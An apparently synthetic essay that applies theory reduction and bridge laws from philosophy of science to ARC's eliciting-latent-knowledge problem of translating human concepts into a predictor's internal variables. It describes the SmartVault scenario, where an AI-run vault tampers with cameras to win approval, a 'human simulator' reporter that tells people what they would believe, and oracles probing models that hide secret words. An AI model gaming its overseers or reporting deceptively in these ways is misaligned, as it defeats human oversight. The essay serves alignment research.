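# Theory Reduction and Bridge Laws as a Way to Map Human Concepts onto an AI's Internal Variables

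## The reporter's translation problem

Theory reduction, a topic in the philosophy of science, concerns pairs of theories that describe the same things at different depths or come from different periods. One pair is the gas laws and statistical mechanics, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Another is Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity. Philosophers ask whether the deeper or newer theory accounts for what the other got right and, if so, what happens to the other's concepts. Physicists kept the concept of temperature once they accepted that gases are made of molecules, and they now identify the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. By contrast, eighteenth-century chemists thought that a substance called phlogiston escaped from burning things, and chemists abandoned that concept after the discovery of oxygen.

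AI safety researchers face a similar question. A machine-learning model that learns to predict some part of the world develops internal quantities that nobody chose to match human words. The people who rely on the model will still want to ask about diamonds, robbers and patients, so somebody has to work out which internal quantity, if any, a word like "diamond" names, and what to do when the best candidate fits only roughly. Philosophers have argued about rough fits for decades, mostly in physics and psychology, and it is worth finding out how much of their work applies to AI models.

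### The vault and the camera

The best-known statement of the AI problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical work on making AI systems act as their makers intend. The paper describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too numerous and intricate for a person to operate, so an AI operates them while people watch the room through a camera.

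The core of that AI is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then considers many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

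People rate only what the video shows, so an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, earns as good a rating as one that stops the thief. People cannot catch this by reading the actions, because they cannot follow them. More cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, since a stronger search may find ways around those too.

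But the model has to predict the video accurately, and keeping track of the tampering can help it do so. If the thief's screen rips a week later, a model that predicts the rip on camera must represent the screen somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" about the screen, but their argument requires only that its internal variables represent facts the footage does not show. The argument is strongest when the tampering later affects the footage, because a predictor would gain little by representing a theft that never changed any frame.

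They propose attaching a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads those internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers clumsily, and hope that it still answers correctly in scenes that people cannot judge.

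Something like a reporter now exists. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer plain-language questions about another language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. They add the activations to the oracle's internal state at placeholder positions in its prompt, next to the question. The oracles were trained on about a million examples, consisting of questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing neighbouring words. In one test, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

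These gains are real, but they start from a low base and are fragile. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the activations of such secret-keeping models can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. The test is also an easy case of the translation problem, because the secret was a word like "moon" or "gold", the model had learned from human text, and the experimenters knew the right answer. It doesn't show what an oracle should answer when the model has no variable for the moon.

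### What the direct translator computes

To describe the reporter they want, Christiano and colleagues model the predictor as a Bayes net. This is a graph in which each node stands for a variable and has a table of probabilities, and each arrow means that one variable depends on another. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and uses it to predict the rest of the video. They assume that a person also reasons with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes. They grant that no trained network is this tidy, but argue that untidiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier, so a method that fails on the tidy case would probably fail on real networks too.

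The reporter they hope for, the direct translator, computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Their example is the human node "where the diamond is", with possible values "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor has no such node. It has one node for every position $(x, y, z)$, whose value gives what is at that position. Write $s(x,y,z)$ for that value, and let $r$ be a function that assigns each position to one of the human options. Then

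$$\text{where the diamond is} = r(x,y,z) \quad \text{for the position at which } s(x,y,z) = \text{diamond}.$$

The translator loops over the positions to find the diamond, looks up which option that position falls under, and sets the human node to that option. To answer a question, it then uses the human nodes a person would have used.

The alternative to the direct translator is the human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters in two worlds with identical footage. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

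Most work on the subject has been about how to make sure that training produces a direct translator. ARC's contest drew 197 proposals, and its organisers grouped most of them by the counterexample that defeats each. All of this work assumes that there is a definite direct translation for training to aim at.

The diamond example makes this look safer than it is. In the formula, "diamond" already appears as a value of the predictor's own nodes, so the two sides share the concept before any translation begins. If the nodes held carbon atoms instead, the translator would first need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and the formula doesn't supply one. The function $r$ has a similar gap. No fixed set of coordinates counts as "inside a robber's pack", so the translator has to find the robber and the pack, which means translating those words too. And if the robber is still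 in the building with the stone in his pack, two of the three options apply at once. A person would know which one was meant, but that knowledge is in the human net and not in the list of positions.

### Ontology mismatch

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. Ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's ontology does not correspond to the human one.

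Christiano and colleagues arrive at the translation problem while trying to repair the training data. If people cannot label the hard scenes because they do not understand enough, perhaps they could adopt a better model of the world. One speculative scheme searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people make the best predictions. They hope the resulting net will add what people lacked, such as how transistors behave, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, so that people can still answer questions about them.

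The search doesn't guarantee this, because it selects for prediction and the net that predicts best may leave out the familiar nodes. People who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well but would have no way to label anything else. The net could also keep a node named "diamond" but change what it stands for, which Christiano and colleagues call just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. They describe mismatches with predictors that model the world as atoms, as well as mismatches at higher levels and messier ones that fit no level.

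They leave open the possibility that the case can be solved. They compare it to living in a simulation and being given its source code, along with a renderer that turns the code into video. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but someone with the code could watch which parts of it change when a person walks across the room, and the right correspondence might soon become obvious. They want, but do not have, an account of how anyone could recognise that a proposed correspondence is the correct one, for any model.

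In a footnote to its description of the direct translator, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges having "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and no explanation of why one should expect them to exist. It offers an informal argument instead. The predictor's net makes good predictions, so some real correspondence must hold between that net and the world. The same reasoning applies to the human net. Direct translation composes the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human net.

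This picture explains why translation should be possible between two models that share no variables. But a net's success in prediction doesn't show that each of its nodes corresponds to something real. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could predict which things would burn and that a candle under a glass jar would go out, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. For a node like phlogiston, the step from reality to the human net has nothing to start from. The problem is less severe for most human concepts, because several things in reality fit the concept to some degree, but the picture doesn't help us choose among them.

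Christiano and colleagues can leave this open because they look for cases in which a training method clearly fails. They need only cases with a clear right answer, so they restrict themselves to unambiguous questions and leave for later the cases in which it is unclear what the reporter should do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses a hoped-for technology that would describe the algorithms inside a model during its training and flag deceptive ones. Even with a complete description of that kind, in the model's own terms, somebody would still have to work out which part of it corresponds to the diamond.

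The essay *Natural Latents* addresses why the functions should exist. It considers two agents that have learned different models of the same environment but make all the same predictions, and examines when one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's. A translation exists when those conditions hold, but the reporter still has to answer questions about human concepts that don't meet them.

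### Reduction, in plain words

To reduce one thing to another is to bring it back to something more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the reduction of heat to the kinetic energy of molecules as an example. It takes another from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in which physiologists have explained headaches once they know in detail the physical and chemical conditions under which headaches occur. Headaches are still real after they have been explained this way. Most reductions are conservative in this sense, and whatever reduces to something real is itself real. Sometimes, though, the newer account replaces the older one. Doctors who explain mental illness as a disorder of the nervous system conclude that there were no demons, rather than that demons are neural events.

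Roughly, one theory reduces to another when the more basic theory can explain why the other works as well as it does. Here $T_B$ is the basic, or reducing, theory, $T_R$ is the theory that one hopes to reduce to it, and $T_R^*$ is a corrected version of $T_R$. The corrected version is needed because most older theories are strictly false, and a false theory cannot follow from a true one.

Galileo's law of falling bodies shows how this works. Let $T_R$ be the law that bodies near the Earth fall with one constant acceleration, and let $T_B$ be Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, the acceleration at height $h$ is $g/(1+h/R)^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration at the surface and $R$ is the Earth's radius, so it decreases with height. It is about 0.003% below its surface value at a hundred metres and about 11% below at four hundred kilometres, where space stations orbit. Newton's theory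 therefore contradicts Galileo's law. But it strictly entails a similar law, $T_R^*$: over small heights, bodies fall with an acceleration that is constant to within a stated error. $T_R^*$ is close enough to $T_R$ that physicists kept the concept of free fall.

Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, lays out this three-theory scheme as several philosophers of mind had formulated it, mainly in order to attack it. In their version, the corrected theory $T_R^*$ uses only the vocabulary of $T_B$. A strong resemblance between $T_R^*$ and $T_R$ justifies keeping the old concepts, while a weak one justifies replacing them.

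In the vault example, $T_B$ is the predictor's model of the world, and $T_R$ is the human description, with its diamonds and pedestals. $T_R^*$ is an image of the human description written entirely in the predictor's variables. It includes the function that loops over positions and the regularities that the computed quantity obeys, namely that it stays where it is unless something moves it and that it shows up on a camera that nothing blocks. This improves slightly on the picture of two correspondences, which connects the two models through reality, because nobody can inspect reality except through some model. The reduction scheme compares the two models directly, and it lets us test a proposed translation by checking how much of what people believe about diamonds remains true when "diamond" refers to the computed quantity. The test inherits the predictor's mistakes, since the image is only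 as accurate as $T_B$.

When a human concept only partly matches any machine variable (any quantity that one can compute from the model's internal state), the reporter has three options. It could identify the concept with the best-matching variable and answer as though the match were exact. It could keep the word but change what it covers, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Anyone who then asked how many fish were in the bay would need to be told about the change. Or it could report that nothing in the predictor's model corresponds to the word.

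The direct translator described in 2021 cannot answer that a human concept refers to nothing, because it has a function for every human node and assigns each one a value. Suppose someone asks such a reporter whether the demon has left the patient. "Yes" implies that there was a demon, and "No" implies that it is still there. A rule could let the reporter reject the question when no internal variable fits the concept well enough, but the threshold for fit can be too strict or too loose. If the rule requires an exact fit, the reporter will also reject questions about diamonds, since no arrangement of atoms has quite the sharp edges and fixed identity that people ascribe to a stone. If the rule always accepts the nearest available variable, the reporter will confidently say where the demon is, because some variable is nearest to "demon" too.

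## Bridge laws: Nagel's derivation of one theory from another

Any rule for when a machine variable fits a human word needs an account of what links the two. The classic account comes from Ernest Nagel, who first published it in 1949, gave the standard version in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and returned to it in 1970. On his account, scientists reduce one theory to another by showing that the laws of the first follow logically from the assumptions of the second. Most later accounts either repair Nagel's or try to do without part of it.

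### Connectability and derivability

Some reductions need no special link between the theories' terms. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, for example, both use distance, time and acceleration in roughly the same senses. Nagel called such cases homogeneous and considered them unproblematic. He focused on cases in which the reduced theory, $T_R$, has a term that the reducing theory, $T_B$, lacks. His main example is temperature, which is missing from Newton's mechanics, whose terms include mass, position, velocity and force.

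Nagel argues on logical grounds that mechanics can't yield a law about temperature unless something is added. The conclusion of a valid deduction can't contain a term that is missing from the premises, except in ways that are useless here. For example, "the gas is heavy" implies "the gas is heavy or the gas is hot", but it also implies "the gas is heavy or the gas is not hot", so we learn nothing about whether the gas is hot.

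From this Nagel drew two conditions. Connectability requires extra assumptions that relate whatever the missing term stands for to something that $T_B$ already describes. Philosophers now call these assumptions bridge laws. Derivability requires that, with the bridge laws added, all the laws of $T_R$ follow from $T_B$. If $F$ is a concept of $T_R$ and $P$ a concept of $T_B$, the textbook form of a bridge law is

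$$\forall x\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Px),$$

which means that anything is an $F$ if and only if it is a $P$.

The derivation uses the two directions of that arrow for different steps. Suppose that $T_R$ contains the law that all $F$s are $G$s, and $T_B$ the law that all $P$s are $Q$s. To derive the first from the second, we need to know that every $F$ is a $P$ and that every $Q$ is a $G$. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* sets out a schema from the philosopher Carl Hempel in which both links run from $T_B$ to $T_R$. Those links aren't enough to derive a general law, because the derivation doesn't cover an $F$ that is not a $P$. Nagel also noted in a footnote that if the link is only "if $P$, then $F$", the laws of $T_R$ will not in general follow.

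Two-way links, by contrast, make derivation almost automatic. We can replace "$F$" with "$P$" in any law about $F$s and add the result to $T_B$ if it isn't already there. Nagel doubted that this would always achieve much, since the added law might contribute almost nothing to what $T_B$ explains.

### From molecules to the gas law

As his example, Nagel derives the Boyle–Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, from the kinetic theory of gases. He only sketches the mechanics, but the steps are short.

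Put $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a cubic box with sides of length $L$. The molecules take up negligible space and bounce off the walls without losing energy. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed $v_x$ and rebounds gives the wall a momentum of $2mv_x$. It crosses the box and comes back after a time $2L/v_x$, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, $L^2$, gives the pressure

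$$p = \frac{N m \langle v_x^2\rangle}{V},$$

where $V = L^3$ is the volume and the angle brackets mark an average over the molecules.

Now a statistical assumption comes in. Nobody can track every molecule, so Nagel divided the box and the range of velocities into many equal cells and assumed that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any of them, subject to limits such as the total energy. No direction is then special, so the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of $v^2$, and

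$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}, \qquad \bar{E} = \tfrac{1}{2} m \langle v^2 \rangle .$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. Every symbol so far belongs to mechanics.

The Boyle–Charles law, which experimenters had established without any theory of molecules, is $pV = NkT$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is a constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The two equations have the same left-hand side but nothing in the first corresponds to $T$. The derivation goes through if we add the bridge law

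$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} kT .$$

Substituting it into the mechanical result gives $pV = \tfrac{2}{3}N \cdot \tfrac{3}{2}kT = NkT$.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the bridge law gives each molecule a mean kinetic energy of $6.21 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. One mole of gas, or $6.02 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, then has a total kinetic energy of about 3,740 joules. Two thirds of that is 2,494 joules, and dividing by the volume of a 25-litre container gives a pressure of about 99,800 pascals, slightly below atmospheric pressure. The same mean energy implies that a nitrogen molecule typically moves at about 517 metres per second, which cannot be calculated from the gas law alone.

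In the bridge law, $\bar{E}$ counts only the kinetic energy of molecules moving from place to place. Nitrogen molecules also tumble, which brings their mean kinetic energy at 300 kelvin to $\tfrac{5}{2}kT$, while for helium atoms it is still $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$. A bridge law that used total kinetic energy would therefore give the two gases different temperatures even when thermometers show the same temperature for both. Someone searching a predictor for the variable that matches "temperature" could easily pick total kinetic energy by mistake, and tests on helium alone wouldn't reveal the error.

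### Conditions beyond logic

Derivability alone is easy to achieve, because anything follows from an inconsistent theory and almost anything follows from premises chosen for the purpose. So Nagel added conditions that go beyond logic. Independent evidence should support the assumptions of $T_B$, and $T_B$ should be fertile, meaning it should lead scientists to new laws about the subject matter of $T_R$ or to corrections of the old ones.

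Nagel admitted that the gas derivation alone does poorly by this standard. Physicists already knew the Boyle–Charles law, and if the kinetic theory yielded no other result, the only evidence for the bridge law would be the law it helps to derive. In that case, he wrote, the kinetic theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered."

The kinetic theory is supported by more than its derivation of the Boyle–Charles law. If physicists drop the assumptions that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, but keep the mechanics, they can derive van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better. For a mole of carbon dioxide compressed into one litre at 300 kelvin, the Boyle–Charles law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar and van der Waals' law gives about 22.4. The theory also connects separate measurements. A constant in several gas laws depends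 on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. Physicists can calculate that number from heat measurements, the jittering of small particles in water, or the structure of crystals, and the values agree. Given these results, the link between temperature and molecular motion no longer looks arbitrary.

A similar problem arises for the reporter. With enough parameters, a reporter can match any set of labelled answers, and the human simulator matches the easy scenes as well as the direct translator does. A good match on those scenes is like deriving one known law and nothing more. A proposed link for "diamond" is better supported if it also yields correct answers of a kind that nobody used in finding it, such as what will happen when someone drags the stone across a sheet of glass.

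Nagel also insisted that claims about reduction must be dated. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical hypotheses about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. By the same reasoning, retraining a predictor may change $T_B$, so engineers would need to recheck the old bridge laws.

### Meaning, convention or fact

Nagel considered three readings of $\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$. It might follow from what the words mean, be a convention that physicists lay down, or be a factual hypothesis.

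Nagel rejected the first reading for temperature. Someone who says that a glass of milk is at 10 °C needn't have heard of molecules, and textbooks on kinetic theory don't establish the bridge law by analysing the word "temperature". He found it harder to choose between convention and fact. Thermometers don't measure the energy of individual molecules, so if the bridge law is the only link between kinetic theory and measurement, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. But physicists can also use experiments on viscosity and heat flow to calculate the mean kinetic energy without a thermometer, then check whether it is proportional to the temperature. With these other links to experiment, the same equation is a hypothesis that could turn out false.

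One objection is that physicists have redefined "temperature" to mean molecular energy, so the derivation needs no extra assumption. Nagel replied that the derivation would then yield a sentence that looks like the Boyle–Charles law but uses "temperature" in a new sense. The old law, about what thermometers measure, would remain underived. Deriving it would require assuming that bodies with a temperature in the old sense also have the matching temperature in the new one, which is the same bridge law.

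The three readings of a bridge law lead to different answers when a reporter is asked "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" If the link were one of meaning, the reporter could answer "Yes" using only the predictor's variables and a dictionary. That might work for "Is there a stone to the left of the door?" if the model tracks positions, but few human concepts can be defined in terms of a model's variables. If the link is a convention, the reporter could honestly say only that the variable its designers chose to call "diamond" has the value "present". That answer would be correct by stipulation, but it wouldn't tell the questioner whether the diamond is there. If the link is a factual claim, the reporter can say "Yes" in the questioner's sense, but the answer may be wrong because the predictor is wrong about the vault or because the bridge law is wrong about diamonds.

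The factual reading is the one we want, and Nagel's discussion suggests that it requires more than one kind of evidence. If the labels on easy scenes are the only link between a machine variable and the word "diamond", then in scenes people can't judge, nothing distinguishes discovering that the variable tracks the diamond from deciding to call whatever it tracks a diamond. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they add no new kind of evidence.

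### Identity or correlation

If the link is factual, it could still mean either that temperature *is* mean kinetic energy or only that the two always go together. Nagel's 1961 chapter supports both interpretations in places. He was more explicit in his 1970 essay *Issues in the Logic of Reductive Explanations*, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed bridge laws to state either that two properties are identical or that a lawful relation connects the things they apply to. Sahotra Sarkar, in *Nagel on reduction* (2015), reads Nagel as a pluralist about both the logical form of the links and how scientists come to know them.

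Lawrence Sklar and Robert Causey, writing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, wanted a stricter account in which reduction depends on identities. The physics of metals shows why. At a given temperature, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is nearly the same from one metal to the next. With that correlation as a bridge law, a physicist could derive laws about the conduction of heat from laws about the conduction of electricity. But nobody thinks that conducting heat *is* conducting electricity. Both happen because electrons move through the metal, and the correlation itself needs explaining.

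Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, raised this objection to Nagel's model using the example of pain. Someone who thinks that minds are not physical can accept that pain always accompanies a certain brain state. A list of such correlations only restates what a reduction was supposed to explain. An identity leaves no correlation to explain. We can ask for evidence that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but it makes no sense to ask why they were always in the same room, because they were one man.

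The opposing view is that bridge laws need only state correlations, because reduction means deriving laws and correlations are enough for that. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann are among those who take this view. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), they defend Nagel's approach in general, arguing that the standard difficulties either disappear on inspection or turn into real philosophical questions that don't refute the model.

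The weaker view is riskier for a reporter. Suppose that in every labelled scene one machine variable, the load on the pedestal, matched the presence of the diamond. A thief who leaves a glass copy of the same weight breaks the match. If the evidence shows only a correlation, the reporter should say something like "the pedestal is bearing the load that has gone with the diamond in every scene that people checked", because "the diamond is there" claims more than the evidence supports. No thief could break a correlation that held by natural law, so a reporter relying on one would be right as often as if it relied on an identity. But the labelled scenes look the same whether a correlation is lawful or accidental, so somebody has to find out why the variable and the diamond go together.

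### When one concept has several realizers

The best-known objection to Nagel's model is that many concepts have no single counterpart in a more basic theory. Hilary Putnam raised it about the mind in the 1960s, arguing that an octopus can presumably be in pain though its nervous system is very unlike ours. Jerry Fodor generalised the objection in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but money may be coins, shells, paper or an entry in a ledger, and physics has no concept that covers all and only the things that count as money. Philosophers call this multiple realization and call the different physical bases realizers.

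Temperature is an example. In a gas, the bridge law equates it, up to a constant, with the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. This formula can fail in a solid, because quantum effects keep the atoms vibrating even at absolute zero. The carbon atoms in a diamond at 300 kelvin have more than twice the mean kinetic energy that the gas formula gives. An oven with all the air pumped out has no molecules to average over, but it still has a temperature because its walls fill it with radiation.

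The link from $F$ to $P$ fails here. Being a gas whose molecules have a certain mean energy is sufficient for having a certain temperature, but it isn't necessary. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom point out in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* that the remaining one-way links, from each realizer to the concept, let scientists explain each particular case of an $F$ but don't let them deduce the laws about $F$s in general.

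For temperature, physicists can do better by finding a more abstract quantity within $T_B$. Let $S = k \ln \Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system with energy $E$. Then

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial E}$$

at fixed volume, for gases, solids and radiation alike. For a simple gas $\Omega$ grows as $E^{3N/2}$, so $1/T = 3Nk/2E$, which rearranges to $E/N = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, the original bridge law. Temperature looked hopelessly varied at the level of molecular motions and turned out to be uniform one step up. That should encourage anyone searching a predictor, since the right machine variable may be a function of many others. But the method works because counting arrangements makes sense for every physical system. Nobody has found a similar quantity for money or pain, and researchers who look inside neural networks often find one human concept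 spread over several features.

Another reply is to join the realizers with "or", so that being in pain is being in state $P_1$ or $P_2$ or $P_3$, and so on. This restores a two-way link, but the list may never end, and we still have no explanation of why its members belong together.

### Splitting the concept

David Lewis and Kim proposed making bridge laws local, so that each applies to only one kind of system. Perhaps no single state corresponds to pain in general, but one may correspond to pain in humans and another to pain in octopuses. On this view, temperature in a gas and temperature in a solid are different properties, each with its own two-way bridge law.

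Kim's favourite example was jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. He asked whether fifty green samples could confirm that all jade is green. If all fifty happened to be jadeite, they would be no evidence about nephrite. A reporter that learned "jade" from labelled scenes containing only jadeite could make the same mistake, and its answers would pass every test until the vault held a nephrite bowl. With local bridge laws, the reporter would first have to work out which kind of thing was in the vault. It could then answer "Yes, and it's nephrite", or admit that it had no bridge law for that kind.

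Local bridge laws cannot state laws that run across the kinds. Heat flows from a hot gas into the colder steel of its container until the two reach the same temperature. If "temperature" means one thing for the gas and another for the steel, there is no single quantity for them to share. Esfeld and colleagues object more generally that "pain in octopuses" is a hybrid of psychology and zoology, and that once such hybrids have replaced the original concept, nobody can explain why the original worked so well for such different creatures. Kim accepted this. In a 1999 paper he concluded that a property with such varied realizers has been reduced "eliminatively", and he later proposed keeping the words as conventions that correspond to no real similarity.

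Esfeld and colleagues want to keep the similarity, so they split the concept too, but by criteria that already belong to $T_R$. For example, jadeite is denser than nephrite, so a dealer with a balance and a bucket of water can sort jade into heavy and light without knowing any chemistry. The heavy kind matches jadeite and the light kind nephrite, and the dealer gets "jade" back by ignoring the difference in density.

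Their own example is the gene. Classical geneticists defined genes by their effects on an organism's traits, and chemically different stretches of DNA can have the same effects. But the different stretches produce those effects by different routes, with different side effects inside the cell. Esfeld and colleagues argue that any such side effect could matter to the organism's survival in some environment, and that a geneticist could then detect it without knowing any chemistry. So geneticists can divide a gene type $F$ into sub-types $F_1$, $F_2$ and so on, according to how each contributes to fitness across environments. Each sub-type has a two-way link to one molecular type. One can then recover the old laws about $F$ by deducing the laws for the sub-types and leaving out the detail.

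This solution works only if the vocabulary of $T_R$ can describe every relevant difference between realizers. The argument for this is that any difference in composition must affect some measuring instrument, and people can describe what the instrument does in ordinary words. That seems to count too much as part of the vocabulary of $T_R$. "The needle moved to the left" is ordinary English, but it isn't a statement of classical genetics, and if it counts as one, almost any physical distinction will count too. A practical problem is that the sub-types exist only after somebody has done the experiments that separate them, and for many human concepts nobody has.

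Still, this reply would give a reporter something useful to say. If a buyer asks about jade without knowing that there are two minerals, the reporter could answer that the bowl is the lighter kind of jade. The buyer can understand and act on that answer, which may not be true of an answer in the predictor's own variables.

### Bridge laws that follow from definitions

On the accounts so far, somebody has to propose the bridge laws and then find support for them. Lewis's functional reduction aims to derive them. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, argue that it improves on Nagel's model because the links are conclusions of an argument and not guesses or stipulations. Lewis's argument about pain has two premises:

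1. Pain is whatever plays a certain role. Roughly, injury causes it, and it causes wincing and a wish for it to stop.
2. The firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role.

So pain is the firing of those fibres. The first premise comes from what people already believe about pain and the second from brain research. Anyone who accepts both must accept the identity. Once all the identities are established, the old theory follows from the new one, as Nagel required, because the beliefs that made up the old theory define the roles.

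Roles usually mention other concepts that also need defining. Believing that it is raining leads people to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so a definition of the belief has to mention a desire, and a definition of the desire has to mention beliefs. Lewis showed how to avoid this circle by defining all the terms at once. The terms refer to the states that stand in the relations the theory specifies, both to one another and to things described in words that aren't being defined.

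In the vault, those undisputed words could be the ones for camera footage and actions, which people and the predictor share. A designer would define "the diamond" by its role, as the thing that stays on the pedestal unless something moves it, that the camera shows when nothing blocks the lens, and that scratches glass. The designer would define "thief" and "pedestal" along with it, then look for machine variables that stand in those relations. Footage from a single scene can't identify the right variables, because a good fake produces the same footage. But the role also covers what the camera would show under other actions, such as sending in a jeweller, and the predictor can compute that.

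Esfeld and colleagues point out that functional reduction doesn't get rid of bridge laws entirely, because somebody still has to recognise an effect described in the terms of $T_B$, such as a muscle contraction, as the wincing mentioned in the role. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to a bridge law in Nagel's sense. Multiple realization is also still a problem. Butterfield and Gomes expect the identities to hold only relative to a kind of creature or system, so functional reduction has the same drawback as local reduction. If we identify pain with the role itself and not with whatever fills it, humans and octopuses share one property, but pain is no longer identical with anything in the brain.

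Another difficulty is that the argument needs exactly one occupant for each role. If two machine variables fit equally well, the argument can't identify which of them is the diamond. If a role includes every belief people hold about a thing, and one of those beliefs is false, nothing fits. For example, the old theory of heat contains the Boyle–Charles law, but carbon dioxide at 25 bar deviates from that law by about a tenth. If the role for temperature required the law to hold exactly, nothing in that gas would fit the role, and a reporter that relied on it would have to say that the gas had no temperature.

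## Schaffner's corrected theory

Most of the laws that philosophers use as examples of reduction are slightly false, as the Boyle–Charles law is for carbon dioxide. A slightly false law cannot follow strictly from a true theory, so these laws cannot meet Nagel's requirement that they do.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), concluded that a formal account of reduction is impossible for general theories. He accepted that Nagel's account roughly fits simple generalisations such as "all ravens are black", but denied that it fits theories like Newton's. Nagel had treated Galileo's law of falling bodies as an easy case, but the law's constant acceleration contradicts Newton's theory, in which gravity weakens with height.

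Galileo's law and Newton's theory predict almost the same fall times near the ground. If we ignore the air, a stone dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds, and Newton's predicted time is about 60 millionths of a second longer than Galileo's. From 400 kilometres, Galileo's law gives 286 seconds and Newton's theory about 300. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have measured the smaller difference, but if Newton's theory is true, Galileo's law is still false, even for a stone that falls off a table.

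Adding the assumption that gravity is equally strong at every height would make the deduction work, but the assumption contradicts Newton's theory, and a deduction from contradictory premises proves nothing. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses has the same problem. The deduction in *The Material Mind*, a book about reducing psychology to neuroscience, includes only the pull between each planet and the Sun. In Newton's theory the planets also pull on one another, so no real orbit is exactly an ellipse.

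Feyerabend also argued that the two theories' terms differ in meaning, so nothing could properly connect them. For example, Newtonian mass is the same for every observer, while many older relativity textbooks use a "mass" that grows with speed. He thought that what philosophers call reduction is really the replacement of one theory by another.

### Schaffner's four conditions

The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner (1967), in *Approaches to Reduction*, offered a more general scheme meant to cover both Nagel's cases and Feyerabend's. He required that a corrected theory, $T_R^*$, be deducible from $T_B$, rather than the old theory, $T_R$, itself. He also set conditions on how the three theories must be related.

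The corrected theory must follow from $T_B$ with the help of reduction functions, which are Schaffner's version of bridge laws. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, explains that each function pairs a term of $T_R^*$ with a term of $T_B$, possibly a complicated one, that applies to exactly the same things. For Galileo's law the functions are trivial, because Newton's theory already contains distance, time and acceleration. The derivation takes one line. At heights $h$ that are small compared with the Earth's radius $R$, Newton's formula for the acceleration simplifies to

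$$a(h) \approx g\left(1 - \frac{2h}{R}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration at the surface.

So $T_R^*$ is the law that the acceleration drops by about three ten-millionths of its surface value for each metre of height. Over the first hundred metres, the omitted terms total less than a billionth of $g$.

Schaffner also required $T_R^*$ to correct $T_R$ by predicting better in nearly all cases and showing what $T_R$ got wrong. The new law does this by including height, which Galileo left out. Surveyors' instruments can now detect the difference in gravity between a floor and a table top, and the new law predicts it correctly. The condition rules out a vaguer law, that bodies fall with constant acceleration to within a stated error. That law is true and also follows from Newton's theory, but it predicts no better than Galileo's. The new law also needs a stated range, because above about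 3,900 kilometres it is less accurate than Galileo's constant.

Next, $T_B$ must explain why $T_R$ worked as well as it did. Galileo rolled balls down ramps a few metres long, and over a drop of two metres gravity changes by less than one part in a million, because the drop is tiny compared with the Earth's radius. We can also use this explanation to see where the old law becomes unreliable. Ricci (2015), in *Intertheoretic Relations in Context*, counts finding the range of an old theory among the main benefits to physicists of comparing it with its successor.

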